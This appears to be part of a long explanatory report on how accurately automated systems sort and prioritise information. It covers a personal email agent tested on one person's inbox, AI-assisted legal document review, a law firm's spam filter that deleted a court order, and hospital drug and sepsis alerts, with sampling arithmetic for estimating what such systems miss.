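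Barnes also said that trust takes years to earn and "can be lost very quickly". Google tests its models on large sets of examples, and its AI overviews cite the emails they draw on so that users can check the overviews against them. These citations help users catch false statements, but they don't help users notice when an overview leaves out an email.

### One inbox, eleven systems

Few people have checked what a personal agent ignores, but Federico Lucca did so for his own inbox in *Measure Before You Train* (2026). Lucca, an independent researcher in Trento, runs an agent called Foyer that decides whether each message needs a reply, a task or no attention. In October 2026 he labelled 231 of his Italian and English emails and compared eleven systems on them.

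Lucca first found that his agent had been mislabelling his mail all along. It used keyword rules and an older language model to label every message with a type, such as "request" or "newsletter". These labels were on his screen every day, but nobody noticed how inaccurate they were until he counted the errors. They were right 28% of the time, while labelling every message an "update" would have been right 57% of the time. The 28% is not an exact estimate of everyday accuracy, because Lucca had chosen the sample partly by these labels, but he concluded that they had never carried any information.

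Lucca then compared a simple classifier he trained on his own labels with language models that had no training on his mail. The table shows the classifier and Gemma 4 26B, the language model that missed the fewest messages. "Noise" means mail the agent should ignore. The middle column shows the same classifier after Lucca set its noise cut-off to minimise the total penalty for its errors.

| | Classifier | Classifier with chosen cut-off | Gemma 4 26B |
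|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, of 68 messages that needed action | 12 (18%) | 7 (10%) | 3 (4%) |
| Left in the inbox, of 119 noise messages | 4 | 33 | 40 |
| Unnecessary tasks | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Unnecessary drafts | 7 | 7 | 21 |

The classifier was more accurate than Gemma at recognising noise (90% against 81%), but it ignored four times as many messages that needed action. An owner who judged by what they saw in the inbox would still have preferred the classifier, because it left 4 pieces of noise there, while Gemma left 40.

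To decide which system was better overall, Lucca put a price on each error:

cost = c × misses + unnecessary tasks + 0.5 × unnecessary drafts + noise left in the inbox

Here c is the number of unnecessary tasks that are as bad as one missed message. If c is 5, the classifier has a weighted error of 69.5 and Gemma 84.5 (lower is better). If c is 10, the classifier has 129.5 and Gemma 99.5. The classifier with the chosen cut-off falls between them both times, at 74.5 and 109.5. So an owner has to know roughly how much a miss matters before they can say which agent is best. With only 231 messages from one person, none of the differences in weighted error between the leading systems was statistically significant.

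Lucca also asked two people to label 60 of the emails without seeing his labels. They mostly agreed with him about what type of message each one was, but he marked 18 as needing a reply and they each marked 5. When he scored the systems against their labels instead of his own, the classifier lost its lead on urgency, replies, tasks and noise, because part of its accuracy had come from learning his habits. This supports the idea that relevance depends on the person, but it also shows that a fairly simple program can learn some of a person's habits from a couple of hundred examples.

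Some of the information Gemma needed, such as whether a sender is a client, a supplier or a relative, often isn't clear from the message. Gemma guessed the relationship correctly 60% of the time. Copying it from another email from the same address was right 98.6% of the time, but this was possible for only 63% of the messages. For the rest, which would include a job offer from a stranger and most spam, Lucca recommends that the agent ask its owner.

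Asking the owner can take little of their time if the agent chooses its questions well. The classifier sometimes marked a message as noise while also predicting that it needed a reply or a task. Lucca flagged those contradictions for the owner instead of letting the agent ignore the messages, and recovered 3 of the 12 misses with 5 flags. The other 9 misses contained no contradiction, so this method could not find them.

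### How accurate sorting has to be

Lucca measured an agent's errors but not how people felt about them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!*, studied whether people prefer imperfect sorting to none. They tested notifications in a virtual-reality simulation of a mixed-reality headset, which overlays digital objects on the wearer's surroundings.

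Eighteen people collected balls in a maze, solved counting problems and read a text while messages kept arriving. With the default system, every message appeared near the centre of their view. With the adaptive system, very urgent messages drifted into the centre, moderately urgent ones appeared by the hand, and non-urgent ones became small icons that people had to turn their heads to see. Participants did each task with both systems. They reported less mental workload and frustration with the adaptive one, and 13 of the 18 preferred it.

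The researchers labelled the messages in advance by how urgent they thought most people would find them. Accuracy therefore depended on how far each participant agreed with the labels, and was not fixed by the researchers. Ignoring a message labelled urgent counted as a false alarm, and promptly answering one labelled non-urgent counted as a miss.

For each participant, Zheng and colleagues added the false-alarm rate to the miss rate and looked at how the total related to the system they preferred. Their statistical model was:

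log(P / (1 − P)) = 7.27 − 12.93 × (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

P is the probability that a person prefers the adaptive system. It reaches 50% when the two rates add up to 7.27/12.93, or about 0.56. That could mean 28% of non-urgent messages interrupting the user and 28% of urgent ones failing to. The model implies a steep drop around this point:

| False-alarm rate plus miss rate | Probability of preferring adaptive notifications |
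|---|---|
| 0.40 | 89% |
| 0.50 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 14% |

People apparently tolerate a lot of error in exchange for fewer interruptions. But the study had 18 participants, 5 of whom preferred the default, so exactly how much error people will tolerate is very uncertain. The link between errors and preference was barely statistically significant.

The same overall accuracy can also produce different totals, depending on how much of a person's mail is important. For a system with the figures reported for Priority Inbox (80% accuracy and a miss rate about 3.5 times its false-alarm rate), the two rates add up to 0.40 if half of a person's mail is important and 0.72 if only a tenth is. Customers therefore can't tell from an advertised accuracy of 80% whether their total will be above or below the threshold.

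A bigger problem is that the total counts a 10% miss rate as no worse than a 10% false-alarm rate. In Lucca's inbox, the classifier's rates add up to about 0.21 and Gemma's to about 0.38. If the headset results carried over to email, most people would like either system but would like the classifier slightly more, even though it missed 12 messages that needed action and Gemma missed only 3.

Participants had little reason to treat misses as worse, because the messages weren't really theirs and missing one had no consequences for them. The researchers judged misses by participants' answers, so a wrongly demoted message that a participant never noticed may have counted as correctly sorted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when people suffer the consequences of missing an urgent message, and that doing so would require a study of people using such a system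 in daily life.

The adaptive system also kept non-urgent messages available behind their icons, and participants checked for leftover messages before the end of each session. Even so, three people worried about missing something, and two of them chose the default system for that reason, although they found it more disruptive. A third person preferred the default in order to review every message and decide personally what to answer.

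## Law firms: a checked discard pile and an unchecked spam filter

A lawyer who misses an urgent message can lose a client's case, whereas people in the headset study lost nothing by missing one. Lawyers still let software judge relevance in at least two parts of their work. In document review, software helps decide which of a client's documents to hand over in a lawsuit, and a spam filter screens the firm's email.

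Document review software and spam filters use similar technology. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the American magistrate judge Andrew Peck (2012) approved software for document review, apparently the first judge to do so. He remarked that everyone who uses email already relies on such technology, because a spam filter is an example. Lawyers have learned to check what the review software discards, but one Florida firm set its spam filter to delete messages permanently without notifying anyone.

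### How software sorts documents for a lawsuit

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. In *Da Silva Moore*, five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of discriminating against women in pay and promotion. MSL had more than three million emails to search. It expected review to cost $5 per document, so reading everything would have cost about $15 million.

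The alternative is technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, in which software learns from lawyers' examples. The plan that Peck approved had six steps:

1. MSL's lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails and marked each one as relevant or not, which also gave them an estimate of how many relevant emails there were to find.
2. They added more examples from keyword searches, including 4,000 documents that matched the plaintiffs' own keywords.
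3. The software compared every email with the examples and scored it from 0 to 100 by how likely it was to be relevant.
4. The lawyers read at least 500 of the emails the software suggested, corrected its mistakes and ran it again. They repeated this up to seven times, and could stop early if the number of emails predicted to be relevant changed by less than 5% and no new highly relevant ones turned up.
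5. They read another random sample of 2,399, this time from the emails the software had rejected.
6. They read everything the software had predicted to be relevant, and handed over what really was.

The plaintiffs could see every email the lawyers marked in the first five steps, including those marked irrelevant, unless it was legally privileged. They could then dispute the marking.

The sample size comes from a standard formula. To estimate a percentage to within 2 points with 95% confidence, the lawyers need

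n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 2,401

A small correction for a collection of three million lowers this to 2,399. The size of the collection hardly matters, so a firm with 30 million emails would need to sample only one or two more.

Both sides agreed that MSL could use the software, but they disagreed about how. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, to keep the cost to $200,000. Peck refused, because nobody yet knew how many important documents would fall below that cutoff. The plaintiffs complained that the plan set no limit on how many relevant emails the final sample could contain before the search counted as a failure. Peck thought it was too early to set one, since one crucial email in the sample would matter more than several that repeated what everyone already knew. That is true, but people who wait to see the sample before deciding what is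 acceptable may talk themselves into accepting whatever it shows.

Peck gave five reasons for approving the software: the parties' agreement, the number of emails, the weakness of the alternatives, the cost, and MSL's openness about the process. He asked what method an objector would use instead, and said the aim was to do significantly better than the alternatives at much lower cost, not to be perfect. He compared the methods first, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments often rejected a model for its errors even though their own were larger. A district judge upheld his orders that April, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

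Many lawyers had been waiting for a decision like this. They may have had no particular doubts about the software's accuracy, but nobody wanted to be the first to defend it in court. The forecasting experiments didn't test this reason for avoiding an algorithm, because their participants did not have to justify their choices to anyone.

### Software against human reviewers

Peck relied partly on *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). The paper compared the two methods by recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. In the inbox that receives 100 messages a day, the agent's recall is 90% and its precision is 64%.

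The data came from a 2009 research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests. For comparison, law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request and marked the relevant ones. The teams could appeal these markings to a senior lawyer, who made the final decision.

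| Subject of the request | Recall, with software | Recall, people alone | Precision, with software | Precision, people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
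| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

On average, the teams using software had people read only 1.9% of the documents. Their precision was much better on four of the five requests. Their recall was clearly better on two, but the difference in average recall could be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that software reduces false alarms than that it reduces misses.

The evidence also comes from good software used by skilled people. Grossman and Cormack studied two of the eleven teams, chosen because they seemed most likely to beat human review. Cormack had worked on one of the two systems, adapting a learning method developed for filtering spam. The differences in precision remained statistically significant after correcting for the choice among eleven teams, but a law firm that buys an average product can't assume it will do as well.

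The human reviewers' misses were mostly plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. They judged that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer, looking for emails about destroying documents, rejected a message whose sender planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. Fatigue and inattention may explain such errors. Grossman and Cormack also cite research showing that people searching for something by eye miss it far more often when it is rare. That would make important messages easy to miss in a folder of hidden mail where only 1 in 86 matters.

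People also tend to overestimate their recall. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, which Grossman and Cormack describe, paralegals searched a database for documents relevant to a legal case. They stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the search must have seemed to be going well.

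### Estimating what is missing

The fifth step of the plan, reading a sample of the rejected emails, estimates the number of misses without anyone having to read the whole pile. The share of rejected documents that are actually relevant is called the elusion rate. To estimate the number of misses, lawyers multiply the elusion rate in the sample by the size of the pile:

misses ≈ (relevant documents in the sample / sample size) × documents rejected

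recall ≈ relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + misses)

Suppose the software rejects 2.9 million emails and the lawyers find 12 relevant ones in a sample of 2,399 of those. The elusion rate is 0.5%, which suggests that the search missed about 14,500 relevant emails. If it found 40,000, its recall was about 73%. The discard pile is so large that even this low elusion rate means the search missed more than a quarter of the relevant emails.

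The estimate is rough because the sample contained only 12 relevant emails. The true number of misses could easily be between 7,500 and 25,000, which would put recall between 61% and 84%. Even if the sample had contained no relevant emails, the pile could still hold about 3,600.

The estimate also depends on how carefully people read the sample. If they overlook 4 of the 12 relevant emails, the estimated recall rises from 73% to 81%, so careless checking can make a search look better.

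### Sampling an inbox

The owner of an inbox can use the same method. The agent in the example hides 86 messages a day, of which 1 matters. Suppose the owner picks n messages at random from several months of hidden mail. Each has an 85 in 86 chance of being one the agent was right to hide, so the chance of finding at least one miss is

1 − (85/86)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, (85/86)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so

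n ≥ log(0.05) / log(85/86) ≈ 256.1

The owner would have to read 257 hidden messages, about three days' worth, for a 95% chance of finding a single miss.

| Hidden messages read | Chance of finding at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 86 | 63% |
| 257 | 95% |

Reading 257 messages at five seconds each would take about 21 minutes. Few people would do that every day, but it is reasonable to do it every few months to check an agent that handles all of a person's mail.

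A sample of this size can expose a bad agent, but the owner couldn't use it to reliably tell a mediocre agent from an excellent one. The sample would contain three misses on average. If the owner finds exactly three, the agent could plausibly be missing between one message every five days and three messages a day, which puts its recall between about 75% and 98%.

Better agents also take longer to check. The stricter agent described earlier hides 92 messages a day, of which 3 matter, so a sample of 91 hidden messages gives a 95% chance of finding a miss. For an agent that hides 86 messages a day but misses only one important message a week, the sample would have to be about 1,800. As a rule of thumb, the sample size is 3 divided by the share of hidden messages that matter.

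Inbox owners have one advantage over lawyers because they alone decide what counts as relevant. Grossman and Cormack calculated that when two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents for a government investigation of a merger, they agreed on only 28% of the documents that either team marked as relevant.

But an inbox keeps changing, unlike the fixed set of emails that lawyers check in a lawsuit. If the owner changes jobs or the company updates the agent, an old sample is a poor guide to what the agent is hiding now.

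### When a language model makes the decision

With predictive coding, lawyers normally read the documents that the software selects. With generative AI, they can instead write instructions describing what is relevant and let a language model decide. In January, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) predicted that language models would not substantially replace the usual review that year. In March, *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* (Cameron, 2026) noted that no court had yet issued an opinion on generative AI for document review. Cameron had watched a mock hearing at a legal conference in which the judge accepted this kind of review based on recall and precision, and he objected to relying on those figures.

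One of the first court decisions on the subject came on 30 June 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn used a tool called Relativity aiR to make the final decision on whether each document answered the plaintiffs' requests, and people checked samples from each category of the tool's decisions. The plaintiffs did not challenge the use of the tool (DLA Piper, 2026), so the court did not rule on whether a language model may make that decision. In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) saw the lack of a dispute as a sign that courts and litigants may be coming to accept this use of language models, provided that people test the results.

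The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, but the court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over. The side receiving the documents can't see what was left out, so it is hard for them to identify a deficiency without an elusion estimate, which is the most direct evidence that a search has missed something.

The plaintiffs also objected that LinkedIn had used 25 search terms to remove documents before the tool processed any. The court allowed this, partly because the plaintiffs had not argued that the terms were too narrow and partly because processing everything would have been expensive. But a sample of the documents the tool rejected doesn't include any that the search terms had already removed. The same problem arises if a spam filter deletes messages before a personal agent reads them. An owner could check the agent's hidden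 folder every month and find no mistakes, even though the spam filter was deleting important mail.

Courts and litigants have handled such checks differently:

- In June 2025, a court hearing sexual assault claims against Uber let the company review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity to check their lawyers' decisions about relevance, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.
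- Two days after the LinkedIn ruling, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant, as Berman and colleagues report.
- In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the two sides simply agreed to share their instructions to the AI, their test results and their elusion rates, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

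The instructions shape every decision that follows. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents the expert would read. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions, so the other side was entitled to see them, but nobody had kept a complete record.

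Cost will probably push more firms towards AI review. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), which closed in November 2026, 18 of the 23 respondents who gave prices for both methods put generative AI in a lower price band per document than on-site review by lawyers. The sample is small, but if AI review is cheaper, firms can more easily afford to check the documents that the AI rejects.

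### The court order that never arrived

In document review, the opposing side has a strong interest in finding relevant documents that were missed, but there is usually no opposing side to look for missed messages in a firm's own email, as a Florida appeal court's opinion in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017) shows.

The law firm Odom & Barlow represented a utility in a dispute over the compulsory purchase of land. On 18 March 2014 the trial court ordered the utility to pay the other side's legal fees, and two days later the court clerk emailed the order to both sides. The utility's lawyers said they learned of it only after the time to appeal had passed, and they asked the court to reissue it so that they could appeal. The award could have reached $1 million, according to Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity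 to Appeal*.

In 2011 the firm had set its email server to delete suspected spam permanently without notifying the recipient. Its computer consultant, William Hankins, had advised against this because the built-in filter was very unreliable and might delete legitimate mail. He called these errors "false positives" because the filter was looking for spam, but for the lawyers they were misses. Hankins recommended paying an outside company to filter the firm's mail, but Richard Barlow, one of the lawyers, refused because of the cost.

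The firm had also set the server not to keep logs, to save disk space, and it had no backups, so nobody could prove what had happened to the order. The clerk's records showed that the firm's server had accepted the email without an error. Hankins thought the filter might have deleted it, and another expert found no trace of it on the firm's computers. The firm had no pile of discarded emails to search or sample.

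The lawyers on the other side received the order by email. While they waited more than a year for the ruling, a paralegal had also checked the court's website for new orders every three weeks. Their lead lawyer had suggested that both sides ask the court for a conference to make sure it hadn't forgotten the case, but Barlow refused. Odom & Barlow asked for copies of the order only after the fees went unpaid for 30 days and the paralegal contacted the firm.

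Florida's rules let a court excuse a party for "excusable neglect", which can include a clerical error or a system that has gone wrong. The appeal court upheld the trial judge's refusal to do so. It held that the judge could reasonably conclude that the firm had deliberately chosen to use a defective email system without safeguards to save money, and that such a decision is not excusable neglect. It added that the firm had a duty to check the court's website, and would have learned of the order in time to appeal if it had checked as often as its opponents did.

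The Florida court cited several similar rulings. In one from 2014, a federal judge in New York wrote that protecting clients requires "something more than blind reliance" on email. These courts expected lawyers to choose a reasonably safe spam filter and have another way to learn about important orders. They did not tell lawyers to stop using filters.

The firm apparently remained reluctant to pay for safeguards even after it missed the order. In 2015, Hankins recommended an online backup service costing about $700 to $1,200 a year. The firm rejected that too, and he eventually stopped working for it. A backup could have shown what the filter was deleting, though it might not have delivered the order in time.

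### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less carefully than one should, usually because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated one for their attention. Lawyers and inbox owners are often in this position, since they delegate the sorting because they have other things to do.

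Checking a reliable system less often is partly sensible. If an owner reads hundreds of hidden messages and finds nothing important, the next check is less likely to be worth the time. But people can reach this conclusion too early. Someone who spot-checks 10 of the 86 hidden messages every day has a 42% chance of finding none of the seven important messages the agent hides that week. Many owners would take a week without finding a miss as a reason to stop checking.

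After they stop, they find even fewer misses, and the agent seems more reliable than ever. Their attention is then lowest when a miss finally occurs. The better the agent is, the longer its owner is likely to go without finding a mistake, so a very good agent can produce the least prepared owner. (Systems that often raise false alarms can cause the opposite problem, undertrust, as hospitals have found.)

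Complacency probably explains only part of what happened at Odom & Barlow. The firm chose the risky setting at the start, against advice and to save money, rather than simply becoming less careful as the filter seemed to work. But the setting also kept the firm from learning that it had chosen badly, because the filter could have deleted important messages every week for almost three years without leaving any sign.

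The document review plan guarded against complacency by scheduling the final check in advance. MSL's lawyers had to read 2,399 rejected emails no matter how well the software seemed to be working, and the plaintiffs would see the results. An inbox owner could schedule a check of hidden mail every three months and decide beforehand what result would make them change the agent's settings. But nobody will hold them to it, so they are likely to stop checking once they stop worrying.

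Having a paralegal check the court website every three weeks took less effort than sampling, and it would have worked even though the filter left nothing to sample. Owners can do the same by occasionally logging in to the bank, the tax office or a child's school to check for anything they missed. This works only for messages that also appear somewhere else and that the owner knows to look for. Odom & Barlow knew that a ruling was coming, but someone who isn't expecting a job offer has nowhere to check for one.

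## Hospital alerts: when people stop heeding a machine's priorities

The lawyers at Odom & Barlow relied too much on a filter whose work they couldn't see. Doctors and nurses often have the opposite problem, because hospital software interrupts them so frequently that they stop taking its warnings seriously.

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against a drug database and the patient's record. If it finds an overdose, an allergy, a duplicate order or a risky combination of drugs, it shows a warning. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the warning. Monitoring software keeps recalculating a patient's risk of some emergency and alerts the staff when the risk passes a threshold. Either kind of alert is a priority judgment, because it puts one problem ahead of whatever the clinician was doing.

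### How often clinicians override alerts

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), van der Sijs recalls that when she was in charge of a Rotterdam hospital's prescribing system, doctors complained to her about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them unread.

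In one study in the review, doctors overrode 57% of the warnings about seven life-threatening drug combinations. At another hospital, doctors overrode about half of allergy warnings at first and about three quarters five years later.

Recent figures are similar. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of warnings about drug combinations and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%. An earlier analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported a rate of 90%.

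The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who get too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, stop giving alerts the attention they need. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* draws on interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some fatigued doctors failed to notice alerts, while others processed them superficially or found them too much effort to interpret.

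But a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They add that fatigue is a more likely explanation if people override every type of alert at similar rates. By that test, the doctors at one hospital in the 2006 review were still paying some attention, since they overrode 85% of alerts about serious drug interactions but only 27% of those about serious overdoses.

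### When overriding is the right decision

A doctor may know that the patient has taken the same combination safely before, that the allergy on record is out of date, or that no better drug exists. In these cases, overriding the alert is good medicine. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies that assessed whether overrides were appropriate. The results varied enormously, even for the same type of alert:

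| Reason for the alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, by study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Patient's old age | 14–57% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |

Some of this variation may arise because researchers define an appropriate override differently. But Poly and colleagues' findings don't support the idea that clinicians are usually careless, or that they are usually right.

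*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests that clinicians can override alerts because of what they know about a patient. It covers 2,361 gene-based warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients who break them down slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings overall, but only 40% when the patient had a prior record of such painkillers, compared with 96% when the patient had none. Many probably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could take it again.

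Most overrides seem to do no harm. In three studies in the 2006 review, harm followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts, and the drug would sometimes have caused that harm even if the doctor had made the best possible decision. Of two studies that checked whether the harm was preventable, one found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none. At a hospital where doctors override 80,000 alerts a year, a rate of 0.8% would still mean 640 preventable injuries.

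If four fifths of a system's alerts are irrelevant, clinicians who override four fifths of them may be relying on it the right amount. They undertrust it when they also dismiss alerts that should have changed their decision, and the override rate can't show how often that happens.

Hospitals can instead force people to comply with alerts. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. But forcing compliance makes the software's mistakes more harmful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that one alert that doctors could barely override delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

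That review covered 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covered only controlled studies of drug interaction alerts, and found eight, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent.

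### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

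| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 alerts, about 1 in 38, identified a patient with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time.

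*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported too many of them. The nurses could see the false alarms, but counting the sepsis cases the alerts missed required a study of thousands of patient records.

Epic had reported that the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without sepsis 76–83% of the time. Michigan's figure was only 63%, and guessing would give 50%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled several outside tests and got 65%, so Michigan's result was not unusual.

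The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis and its onset. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore be credited with predicting sepsis that doctors had already recognised. A personal agent could seem accurate in the same way by alerting its owner to messages the owner was about to open.

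Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored 82–92% on the measure Epic had used, against 65–84% for the original. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the original.

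So the model is much better, but 74–87% of the patients it flagged at that threshold still didn't have sepsis. It may also miss more cases than were counted in the test, because the definition of sepsis required a clinician to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as a miss.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting them for a while after each one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using records from three Boston-area hospitals. When they assessed every prediction separately, the second version of the sepsis model raised 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours made the model barely better than guessing, probably because an early false alert often silenced a later true one. An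 owner who silences a personal agent for the afternoon after one pointless interruption similarly risks missing a later alert that matters.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Urgent messages are probably rarer in most inboxes than sepsis is in a hospital. Suppose 1 message in 500 is urgent, and an agent catches 90% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 5,000 messages, 10 are urgent, and the agent flags 9 of them. It also flags about 250 of the other 4,990, so only about 3.5% of its alerts are for urgent messages.

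The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of messages that are urgent, c is the share of urgent messages the agent catches, and f is the share of other messages it wrongly flags. The agent's 5% error rate sounds low, but it applies to almost the entire inbox.

An owner who receives 100 messages a day would get about five alerts a day and wait five or six days for a real one. Catching every urgent message would hardly help, since it would raise the share of real alerts only from 3.5% to 3.9%. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference:

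| Other messages wrongly flagged | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1.2 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 47% |

The share of sepsis alerts that were real depended heavily on how common sepsis was. At Oregon Health & Science University, the second version wrongly flagged 12% of patients without sepsis, compared with 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Yet 26% of the alerts in Oregon were real, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. A company that tests its agent on an inbox full of urgent messages will therefore overestimate how often the agent's alerts will be right in an ordinary inbox.

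By contrast, the rarity of urgent messages makes an agent's silence more reliable. The agent in the example stays silent about roughly 4,740 of the 5,000 messages, and only one of those is urgent, so its silence is right 99.98% of the time. An agent that never raised an alert would still be right 99.8% of the time. Although the first agent catches nine urgent messages in ten and the second catches none, owners would struggle to tell them apart by how often their silence turned out to be right.

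### Responding to alerts and trusting silence

Researchers who study alarms treat compliance and reliance as separate responses. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Reliance in this sense is narrower than acting on a system's judgment without checking it, which can include obeying an alert.

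Ideally, people would base their compliance on how many alerts are real and their reliance on how often silence is safe. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. In the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues, misses had the expected effect, but false alarms reduced both. The students' response times show what the loss of compliance looked like:

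| Automated aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Share of alerts that were real | Seconds to respond to a failure when the aid raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40 | 100% | 0.41 |
| Missed failures | 8 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Raised false alarms | 72 | 56% | 1.69 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms still responded to 93% of the real alerts, but they took almost twice as long as students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the same kind of trial. Dixon and colleagues think the slower students were checking the gauge before they believed the alert.

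It is less obvious why false alarms also made students trust silence less. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the aid as generally unreliable. But students with the false-alarming aid also heard nine times as many alerts as those whose aid missed failures, and the interruptions may have disrupted their steering. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

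The conditions also differed from those in a hospital or an inbox. Half of the trials contained a failure, so the miss-prone aid was wrong 44% of the time when it was silent, whereas the agent in the inbox example is wrong about once in 4,700 messages when it is silent. Owners also lack the advance warning and feedback that the students had, so they would probably keep relying on silence for much longer.

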